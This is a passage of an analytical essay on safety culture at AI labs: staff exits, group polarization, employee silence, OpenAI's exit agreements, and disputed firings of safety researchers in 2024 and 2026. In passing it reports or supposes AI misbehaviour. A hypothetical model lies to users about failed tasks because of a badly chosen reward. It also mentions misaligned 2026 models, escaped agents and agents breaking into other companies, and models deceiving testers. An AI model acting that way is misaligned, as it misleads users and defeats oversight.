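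OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn, and the company and the researchers dispute the reasons. But 华尔街见闻 also reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research there, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September and took a seat on the committee with final approval over safety decisions. He had written that there was a serious risk of AI causing an irreversible loss of control in the very near future. So someone at least as alarmed as Robinson gained power over launches less than a month before Robinson's essay appeared.

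### The case for spreading safety staff through research

Suppose a separate safety team receives a finished model four weeks before launch and finds that it lies to users about tasks it has failed. The cause may be a reward that somebody chose months earlier. Retraining the model would take months, so everyone argues about whether a filter would be enough. A safety researcher who had sat with the training team could have questioned the reward when it was still easy to change. Chen makes essentially this argument, and it is a good one.

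The Next Web adds that people can get into the habit of sending warnings to a central team and then forgetting them, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists in with the engineers. This also has a social advantage, because engineers are more likely to believe a warning from someone who helped them fix a bug last week than from a department they meet only before launches. If informational influence works in labs as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, a few respected safety researchers could change the opinions of a whole training team.

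The influence can also go the other way. A safety researcher whose manager needs the model by March may start to see delays as the manager does, or may still object but say so less often. Critics of the 2026 merger argued that a safety team that reports to the head of research has less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately. Spreading safety researchers across teams also makes it harder to judge a model's combined risks. A model might be slightly worrying in biology, in cybersecurity and in its ability to act alone, and each specialist could reasonably approve it even though someone who saw all three results would not.

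A company could place its safety researchers in training teams. To help preserve their independence, it could have someone outside those teams decide their pay and let any of them appeal to an independent committee before a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could serve as that committee, but the April 2025 framework that described its role did not name its members.

### Telling integration from dilution

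A company that gives its safety staff more influence by spreading them out can have the same organisation chart as one that is quietly getting rid of them, but what happens afterwards should differ.

| What to look at | If safety staff gain influence | If they lose it | What is public about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | Bad test results delay or stop some of them | Dates hold and testing gets shorter | Nine days of safety testing for GPT-4o in 2024; a slowed model and a shelved launch in 2026 |
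| Vetoes | Known people can block a release and sometimes do | Nobody can say who decides | OpenAI has not said who made the August 2026 decision |
| Staff time | Hours spent on safety hold steady or grow | People keep their titles but drift into product work | About 200 people on safety in 2026, by a board member's count, but no figures for hours |
| Computing power | Teams usually get what they ask for | Leaders keep refusing | Refusals to Superalignment in 2023 and 2024 |
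| Training plans | Safety staff change them early | Safety staff write a report at the end | Chen's stated aim, without examples |

The row on launches is the most favourable to OpenAI. In early August 2026, the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. Constantin reports that around the start of October it shelved the launch of a model called Astra, which had failed its safety tests. Both decisions came after the reorganisation, and a company that had stopped listening to its safety staff would probably not have made either.

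However, a delay is weaker evidence of safety staff's standing when the company has little choice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, did not doubt that Altman understands the danger of advanced AI, but thought OpenAI paused training in 2026 mainly because its models were misaligned and its oversight was inadequate. He quotes Joshua Saxe, who attributed the pause to self-interest rather than enlightened leadership. A delay would be stronger evidence if it cost the company a lot of money and addressed a danger customers would never have noticed.

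Vetoes are also a poor measure of a safety team's power. If product managers expect the team to block a bad launch, they will fix the problem first, so a powerful team might never use its veto, just like a team that is afraid to use it. Staff time would be easier to measure. OpenAI could ask everyone who worked on Preparedness in June 2026 how they spent their time last month, and publish the totals.

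### Other labs

Leike's move allows a rough comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in May 2024, the same month he left OpenAI, and wrote that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there. According to Fortune (2024), his new team's subjects included automated alignment research and scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI. OpenAI had given its Superalignment team much the same programme ten months earlier. Anthropic's safety staff therefore gained a well-known leader and a team just as OpenAI's lost theirs.

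Anthropic's safety staff have made gains, but they may also have lost some leverage, even though nobody dissolved a team. In February 2026 the company dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A written commitment helps a safety team because its members can cite a rule when they ask for a delay, instead of asking for a favour.

Rohin Shah and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. This is good evidence that the team had staff and access to leadership, but not that it controlled launches. Obsolete noted in April 2025 that Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many considered the most capable model available.

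### From structure to belief

After Superalignment closed, a Lawfare writer thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. It is well documented that OpenAI made a public promise, that both of the team's leaders resigned and that the company dissolved the team. The claim that OpenAI refused the team's requests for chips rests on anonymous sources and Leike's own complaint. Outsiders can only guess what OpenAI's leaders believed. They may have distrusted Sutskever's colleagues after he voted to remove Altman, thought that testing current models was a better use of researchers, or wanted the chips for ChatGPT. They could have had any of these motives without lowering their estimate of the danger.

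Altman's public statements don't fit the *Lawfare* explanation very well either. He sounded more worried in the summer of 2026 than he had the year before, while his company was rearranging its safety teams. In September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Public statements are weak evidence of how concerned he was, but they suggest his concern was growing.

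The effect on employees' beliefs is also uncertain without before-and-after surveys. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 described growing alarm, which is evidence against the idea that losing safety teams had made staff complacent. The escaped agents probably explain much of that alarm. But a reorganisation can also frighten people, especially those who knew what the old team had been working on and can't see who has taken it over. Others who never followed that work may worry less because they no longer hear about it.

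An employee who loses trust in a lab's leadership can also come to see AI as more dangerous, even without learning anything new about the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and in its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

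## Group polarization and the effect of departures

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company lost one of the employees most worried about AI risk. If enough people like him leave, the average opinion inside a company changes even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Discussion can also change the average through group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after talking than before. This is plausible at a lab whose staff chose it partly for its views on AI.

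### Experiments on like-minded groups

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that group discussion can strengthen attitudes the members already hold. Psychologists in the early 1960s had thought that groups were simply more willing than individuals to take risks. In the 1969 study, secondary school students in Paris privately marked how far they agreed with a series of statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans. Groups of four then discussed each statement until they agreed on an answer, and afterwards the students marked their own answers again. The students started out mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes grew stronger after discussion. The change persisted in the final private answers, when the students no longer had to agree with anyone, whereas many of Asch's subjects had said things in public that they did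 not believe.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, ran a similar experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado, some from mostly liberal Boulder and the rest from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The researchers screened participants to make sure that they fitted their city's politics. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after discussing global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups of about six. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. In a working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie also reported that the gap between the two cities grew and that opinions within each group became more alike.

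If labs work the same way, two companies that start with different outlooks, and whose employees talk mostly to their own colleagues, should grow further apart in their views, and opinion within each should become more uniform. But the Colorado groups talked only briefly and largely about values, whereas people at labs discuss risk repeatedly, and new AI models can show that some of them were wrong.

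### Why talking makes opinions more extreme

One explanation for group polarization is that a group which leans one way knows more arguments on that side. Suppose three engineers are discussing whether their next model will be dangerous. They all know the same reassuring argument, that the last model passed its tests, and each knows two alarming arguments that the others haven't heard. After they talk, each knows six alarming arguments and still only one reassuring one. If their confidence that the model is dangerous equals the share of the arguments they know that are alarming, it rises from 67 percent to 86 percent, even though nobody has exaggerated or tried to please anyone.

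The result depends on which arguments are new to people. If all three engineers had known the same two alarming arguments and each had brought a different reassuring one, they would have ended with two alarming arguments and three reassuring ones, and their confidence would have fallen to 40 percent.

Some arguments may also be easier to make than others, regardless of who is in the group. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 citizens. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the figure their median member had favoured before deliberating, and the researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favoured arguments for higher awards. Discussions of AI could have similar asymmetries. An alignment researcher who thinks of a new way for a model to deceive its testers has something to show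 colleagues, while one who thinks the danger is small can mostly point out only that nothing terrible has happened yet. In a launch meeting, people who can name waiting customers may have the advantage.

The other main explanation is that people compare themselves with others in the group. An employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent may see herself as one of the people who take it seriously. If she then hears admired colleagues say 20 and 30 percent, she may raise her own figure to keep her place among them, even if they give no reasons. On a team that admires calm, she might lower it. This is close to what Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, while sharing arguments is closer to what they called informational influence.

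Daniel Isenberg reviewed this research in 1986, pooling 33 effects from 21 published papers. He concluded that arguments and comparison both contribute to polarization, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

That makes polarization harder to condemn, because people who hear new arguments should sometimes change their minds. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely at first, and three colleagues each have an independent clue that is right 60 percent of the time, as in the cascade model. If all three clues point to danger, each colleague should be 60 percent sure of danger alone and about 77 percent sure after they share their clues. That added confidence would be unjustified if the clues all came from the same test, or if someone with a clue pointing to safety had decided not to join the company.

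### When the average moves and nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical company, ten employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70 percent. The three most worried resign and start their own company.

| | All ten | The seven who stay | The three who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 20.3% | 7.6% | 50% |
| Median estimate | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| People who say 10% or more | 6 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

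Surveys of the old company before and after the resignations would show average worry falling by almost two thirds, even though all ten people still think what they thought before and the mean across the two companies is still 20.3 percent. A reader might wrongly credit reassuring test results or blame the management for the drop.

The resignations can then affect what people say. The employee who puts the risk at 20 percent used to be close to the average and is now the most worried person in the company. Most employees used to put the risk at 10 percent or more, and now most put it lower. If the seven who remain discuss the danger, they have fewer alarming arguments to share, so polarization could push their estimates down further. At the new company, polarization could push estimates up.

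Hiring can undo much of this. If the new company's founders recruit seven people who each say 10 percent, its mean falls from 50 percent to 22 percent, close to where the old company began. A breakaway group will keep its outlook as it grows only if it recruits people who already share that outlook or persuades new recruits to adopt it.

The economist Albert Hirschman described the wider problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. An organisation that is easy to leave can therefore lose its best critics before it learns much from them. Loyalty keeps some of them long enough to try voice, and managers pay more attention to a complaint when they know the person could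 leave.

Hirschman also noticed that exit is less of an escape when an organisation's actions affect everybody. Parents can take their child out of a bad local school, but the school still affects the town they live in. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from a lab is still affected by its models. People in that position may stay to stop things getting worse, or leave and keep objecting from outside.

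### The founding of Anthropic

In Hirschman's terms, Dario Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with him chose exit over voice. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling products, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. In 2023 he told *Fortune* that the group had shared the beliefs that models would keep improving with more computing power and that this had to go together with work on alignment.

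He gave these explanations years later, when Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and had an interest in presenting the split as principled. In its December 2020 announcement, OpenAI said more vaguely that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

Other accounts give more weight to quarrels over control and credit. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives. The safety community supported the new company, which said it would put safety first. Prominent figures recommended that engineers apply, and wealthy allies invested. The essay objects that Anthropic then moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards commercial models for Amazon and the military. If so, the company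 changed as it grew, but this does not show that its founders were insincere in 2021. Ambition and worry about safety could also have motivated the same people, since researchers who think they would be more careful than their bosses have a reason to want control.

OpenAI later became more worried about risk than the ten-person example might suggest. Paul Christiano also left around the start of 2021 to found his own research organisation, but Jan Leike joined at about the same time. Two and a half years later, OpenAI announced Superalignment. By then Ilya Sutskever, who had stayed through the split, was among the most worried people in the company.

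The split also made later exits easier. In 2020, worried OpenAI researchers who wanted to work on frontier models at a company more to their liking had to found one. By 2024, researchers in that position could move to Anthropic, as Leike did after he resigned. By Hirschman's argument, this would weaken voice at OpenAI, because the people most likely to complain now had somewhere else to go.

### OpenAI's losses in 2024

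Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike did, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI concentrated on products, and did not describe the departures as a protest.

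He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. His doubts began before the board crisis of November 2023, but the removal of three safety-focused board members "sort of sealed the deal". He could not speak for everyone who had left, and he had himself been gone for four months. Some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about risk crucial, but did not address his count.

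Losing almost half of a small group hardly changes the average opinion in a large company. OpenAI had roughly 1,000 employees in the spring of 2024. If, to use invented estimates, the 30 safety staff put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and everyone else put it at 5 percent, the company's mean would have been about 6.4 percent. After 14 of the 30 left, it would have been 5.7 percent. If OpenAI then grew to 3,000 people by hiring staff who also put the chance at 5 percent, the mean would have fallen to 5.2 percent, almost as large a drop as the departures caused. The effect would be small for any similar numbers.

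The losses probably mattered more in particular meetings. A launch review that used to include two people who worried about loss of control might now include one, and Asch found that people conform much less when they have even a single ally. Kokotajlo warned those who remained about groupthink. He said that a company's idea of a reasonable view "is shaped by what the majority thinks" and by people's incentives, so it was no surprise if each lab concluded that its winning the race would benefit humanity.

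Goldman notes that the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, like Yann LeCun, considered the safety community's fear of human extinction overhyped. Someone who agreed with them might say that the departures brought OpenAI closer to the mainstream, because the people who left had talked one another into an extreme position.

Any complacency among OpenAI's staff did not last. Two years later, after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, its researchers were publicly asking for a slowdown. A dramatic event can evidently alarm people outside safety teams.

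### Looking for polarization inside the labs

No public data track the same lab employees before and after they discuss risk, so polarization inside labs is an inference from experiments on other people. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant once, and Anthropic's August 2026 survey likewise provides only one set of answers. To detect polarization, a lab would have to collect private opinions, let people talk and then ask again, as the Colorado researchers did. It would also have to record who joined and who left in between, or it might mistake the effect of a few resignations for a change in people's opinions. Sunstein has observed that institutions usually prefer to deliberate and seldom just average their members' separate judgments, so most labs are unlikely to have such figures unless they set out to collect them.

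The available evidence suggests that many people, like Hubinger, were worried before they arrived. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that AI leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) reports that many of his colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building, and that fear of extinction is not a fringe view inside the labs.

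Many AI researchers outside the labs also take this risk seriously. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Jasmine Sun often heard similar figures from lab researchers. If years of discussion had driven lab employees as a whole to an extreme, the gap between them and outside researchers would probably be larger. However, a company-wide figure could hide polarization between teams, for example if discussion had raised a safety team's estimate to 50 percent and lowered a product team's to 1 percent.

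OpenAI and Anthropic have not obviously moved apart as the Boulder and Colorado Springs groups did. In the autumn of 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that Altman and Amodei gave speeches there very similar to his own. Speeches by two chief executives are weak evidence about thousands of employees, but both companies had been through much the same year and, unlike the Colorado groups, could see each other's failures.

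### Whether worried employees should leave

Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted he had once played down the danger because he wanted to go on doing work he loved. He did not condemn people who stay at AI companies, and he conceded they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work in the companies was not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with their goal of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

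If only the most worried employees leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped between leaving their jobs to less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. The effect of their departure depends on what they achieve by staying. A researcher who can delay a dangerous launch loses significant influence by leaving, but one whose warnings nobody reads loses little and may be heard better from outside.

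Alexander made the best-known case against a general call to quit. He was arguing against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", rather than replying to Bengio in particular. SURA is the position that worried people, companies and countries should all stop, regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause, which Alexander calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, humanity's chances depend on Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously are ahead at the critical moment and use their lead to make AI safe. They can't do that if everyone who takes alignment seriously has resigned.

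Mowshowitz accepts that a great deal may depend on what happens if no pause comes, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously help make a pause more likely, and that reasonable versions of SURA would probably help on balance even under Plan C. Hubinger's public agreement with Jacob Coxon lends Mowshowitz some support, since Coxon's resignation gave others an occasion to speak up. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier resignations with similar warnings had not drawn such endorsements from key staff.

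Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C on different grounds. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because in both cases a group decides that it is good and must therefore get there first. He believes, with only medium confidence, that the AI scene in the San Francisco Bay Area has gone from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Such a shift is roughly what one would expect from people who discuss the future mostly with those who already share their aims.

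The same could happen among people who want everyone to quit. Alexander believed that SURA had become the consensus in the online communities where much of this debate takes place. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Ben Pace (2026) strongly disagrees with Alexander but notes how much criticism Alexander was getting from people Pace respects, and says that the strongest argument should win, not the loudest. A lab employee who reads those forums every evening may therefore face as much pressure there to leave as they face at work to stay.

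Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 even though he thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future. He thought working there might be the best way for him to help, partly because he could work on Claude's character, but he was not confident of this. A commenter on his essay argued that lab employees need an explicit plan for correcting the bias that comes from spending most of their time with like-minded people, and that the same applied to AI pessimists.

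Employees who leave a lab also lose access to its unreleased models, so their knowledge starts to go out of date at once and their later warnings become easier to dismiss. Benton's next job was at METR, which assesses the risks of the companies' systems from outside. He doubted that the public would ever support restraint while only the people building the most advanced models could see them.

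## What keeps employees silent

An employee who stays at a lab hoping to make it more careful has to speak up at some point. In other industries, people who think something is seriously wrong often don't tell their managers, and organisational researchers have explained why in some detail. Lab employees face additional pressures, partly because they hold very valuable shares and know secrets that competitors and foreign governments want.

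### Cost, effect and loyalty

Suppose an engineer thinks her lab is about to release a model that it hasn't tested enough. She owns shares worth $2 million and sees a 3 percent chance that a blunt objection would cost her all of them, so her expected loss from objecting is $60,000. She also sees a 2 percent chance that the objection would delay the launch. For objecting to make sense, a delay would have to be worth at least $3 million to her. Even if she never does this calculation, an employee who isn't very frightened may still stay silent if she doubts that anyone will listen.

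A delay might be worth far more than $3 million to the public, but the engineer would bear the whole cost of her objection and receive a tiny share of the benefit. If she cares a lot about strangers and believes the model could kill many of them, the benefit to them should outweigh her loss. Even then, she can tell herself every year that it is better to keep her job and object to the next year's model, which will be more dangerous.

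Loyalty can lead employees to speak up or to stay silent. Hirschman expected loyal members of an organisation to stay and complain, at least for a while. But a loyal engineer may want to protect her friends on the launch team, or worry that a public complaint would help a competitor she considers more reckless. She may argue fiercely at work but say nothing outside it, so outsiders would wrongly assume she agrees with her employer.

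### Research on silence at work

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence spreads through an organisation when employees share the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it isn't worth the effort. They traced these beliefs partly to managers who dislike criticism, think they know best and treat agreement as a sign that the organisation is healthy. Employees tell one another how managers react, so a newcomer can learn to keep quiet without having had a complaint rejected.

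In 2003, Morrison, Milliken and Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85 percent of whom recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. The most common reason, mentioned by 30 percent, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Slightly fewer worried about damaging a relationship, a quarter thought that speaking up would be futile, and 22.5 percent feared retaliation. The sample is small and the interviewees did not work at AI labs, but the study suggests that some silence at a lab would be ordinary and is therefore poor evidence that the company is unusually repressive.

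Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish its members for speaking up. Amy Edmondson measured it in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She asked members, for example, whether their teammates held mistakes against them. People outside each team who knew its work rated how well it learned and performed. Teams with more psychological safety sought feedback and discussed errors more, and this learning was associated with better performance. Confidence that the team could do its job did not predict learning once Edmondson controlled for safety. She measured everything over a short period, so success may have made teams feel safe rather than the reverse.

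Edmondson also found that psychological safety differed between teams in the same company. Employees on one team at a lab could therefore challenge their manager routinely while those on another are afraid to. Former employees who disagree about whether people could speak openly at OpenAI may all be describing their own teams correctly.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) identifies five unspoken beliefs that people act on when they censor themselves: that a boss will take criticism of existing practice personally, that people should not speak without solid data or a solution, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up harms a career. The research consisted of 190 interviews at a large technology company and three further studies using surveys and written scenarios. People who held these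 beliefs more strongly were more often silent, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences such as the boss's behaviour. Employees can bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, so a lab's managers may face silence that they did nothing to cause.

The belief that employees need solid data or a finished solution before speaking up is probably the most damaging to discussions of catastrophic risk. An engineer who suspects that a future model will deceive its testers can't produce data from that model, and nobody has a finished solution to offer. Waiting for evidence before complaining is sensible in most companies, but in a lab it would keep employees from mentioning the dangers they would most want to catch early.

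### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays employees partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over several years. People who leave a company normally keep whatever has vested. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. The release included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and a promise not to disclose the agreement itself. Anyone who signed and then broke those promises could also lose the equity.

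OpenAI was a private company, so employees could usually turn equity into cash only at sales that it organised. In a second article for Vox, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, Piper reported that the company could exclude people from those sales. She also found that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign, which is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk what could be most of their savings.

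Altman replied to the first article on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said that OpenAI had never taken any back, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then reported that his signature was on corporate documents from April 2023 that gave the company similar powers. This doesn't settle what he knew, because chief executives sign documents they have not read closely. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from the non-disparagement promise unless the promise was mutual.

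The threat to take back equity could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people had to decide whether to sign before they knew what the company would do. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. People with children or debts might reasonably have decided differently. The next month, he and others signed the "right to warn" letter, which asked labs to give up such agreements.

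The agreements also make OpenAI's history harder to interpret, because some of the company's apparent harmony before May 2024 may have resulted from them. An employee who left and said nothing might have been content, or might have signed one. Because signers were banned from disclosing the agreement, outsiders couldn't tell which, and current employees couldn't learn how many of their former colleagues had wanted to object.

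### Limits on publishing

Employees who can argue freely inside a company may still be unable to publish what they find. Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on research about AGI risks at OpenAI, and Brundage complained about publication limits when he resigned. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". In 2022, he and his colleagues had expected labs to evaluate long-term risks, voluntarily commit to responses, and use the results as a template for laws, but legislators can't use results that a communications department has held back.

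The economist Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in September 2025, described a similar pressure in economic research. In a parting message to colleagues, which *Wired* reported that December, he wrote that the economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. *Wired*'s sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, such as job losses. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that he wanted to discuss hard subjects, but that OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution and should take responsibility for solutions. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

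Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, since reporters will treat a paper by OpenAI's staff on job losses as the company's own forecast. It also gives the company a respectable reason to delay almost any unwelcome paper. Economists who expect such delays may choose another topic, which leaves no rejected paper to complain about. Cunningham's complaint concerned economics, not catastrophe, which suggests that the pressure at OpenAI came from a general concern for its reputation.

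### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on reasoning and for a time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that both men allegedly leaked confidential information, and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever. McKay's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking* adds that the firings followed an internal investigation, but OpenAI did not disclose its findings.

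On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought OpenAI had already revealed this timeline by giving Superalignment a public four-year deadline.

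Aschenbrenner also said that the document was not the main reason for his dismissal. The previous year he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and he sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning for this. He said that when he was dismissed, someone told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

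OpenAI disputed this, telling the *New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated his concerns but that they had not led to his departure. It also said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including its security. Neither side has published the documents that would let outsiders check.

By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI punished him for going over his bosses' heads, which breaks one of the unspoken rules Detert and Edmondson describe. OpenAI says he broke a written rule, one that most companies have. Colleagues who heard both accounts could have learned from either one to ask permission before showing a document to anyone outside the company.

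In another disputed dismissal, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in early 2026 who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by the radio station KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The sequence of events proves little about why she was fired, because an employer can have a sound reason to dismiss someone who has also made an inconvenient objection.

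### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had studied how well people can monitor AI models by reading the models' written reasoning, and had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can keep up.

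According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, OpenAI began looking for a leak after a September article about its Astra model. The article described a design that improved Astra's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. In September, its security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

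EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports, citing the same investigation, that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said this was not its only reason for firing them. Investigators can't check deleted messages, which may explain some of the company's suspicion. But many people use that setting as a routine precaution, so the missing messages don't show what the three had disclosed.

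On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source for the Astra article and say they don't know who was. They point out that the article damaged their own attempts to get several companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

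Each of them had a separate explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. By the letter's account, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
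- Wang said that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email as the reason. She had received the access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but this did not happen. The executive's messages stayed mixed with her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes.

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says that on his last day OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three dismissed employees, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information. The company did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

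In its fullest public reply, on 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company alleged "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

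NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo to staff from an unnamed research leader who "strongly" agreed with three fired researchers' recommendations to keep outside safety auditors in the company, keep models monitorable and let employees talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

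The three researchers say they followed the company's working norms, while OpenAI says they broke its policies. Both could be true, because in many workplaces people routinely do things that a written policy forbids, and managers know it. It is also possible that OpenAI found something much worse than the researchers admit, or that it used minor violations to remove people who had become inconvenient. OpenAI has not published the details that would show which explanation is right.

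### An open culture and a feared change

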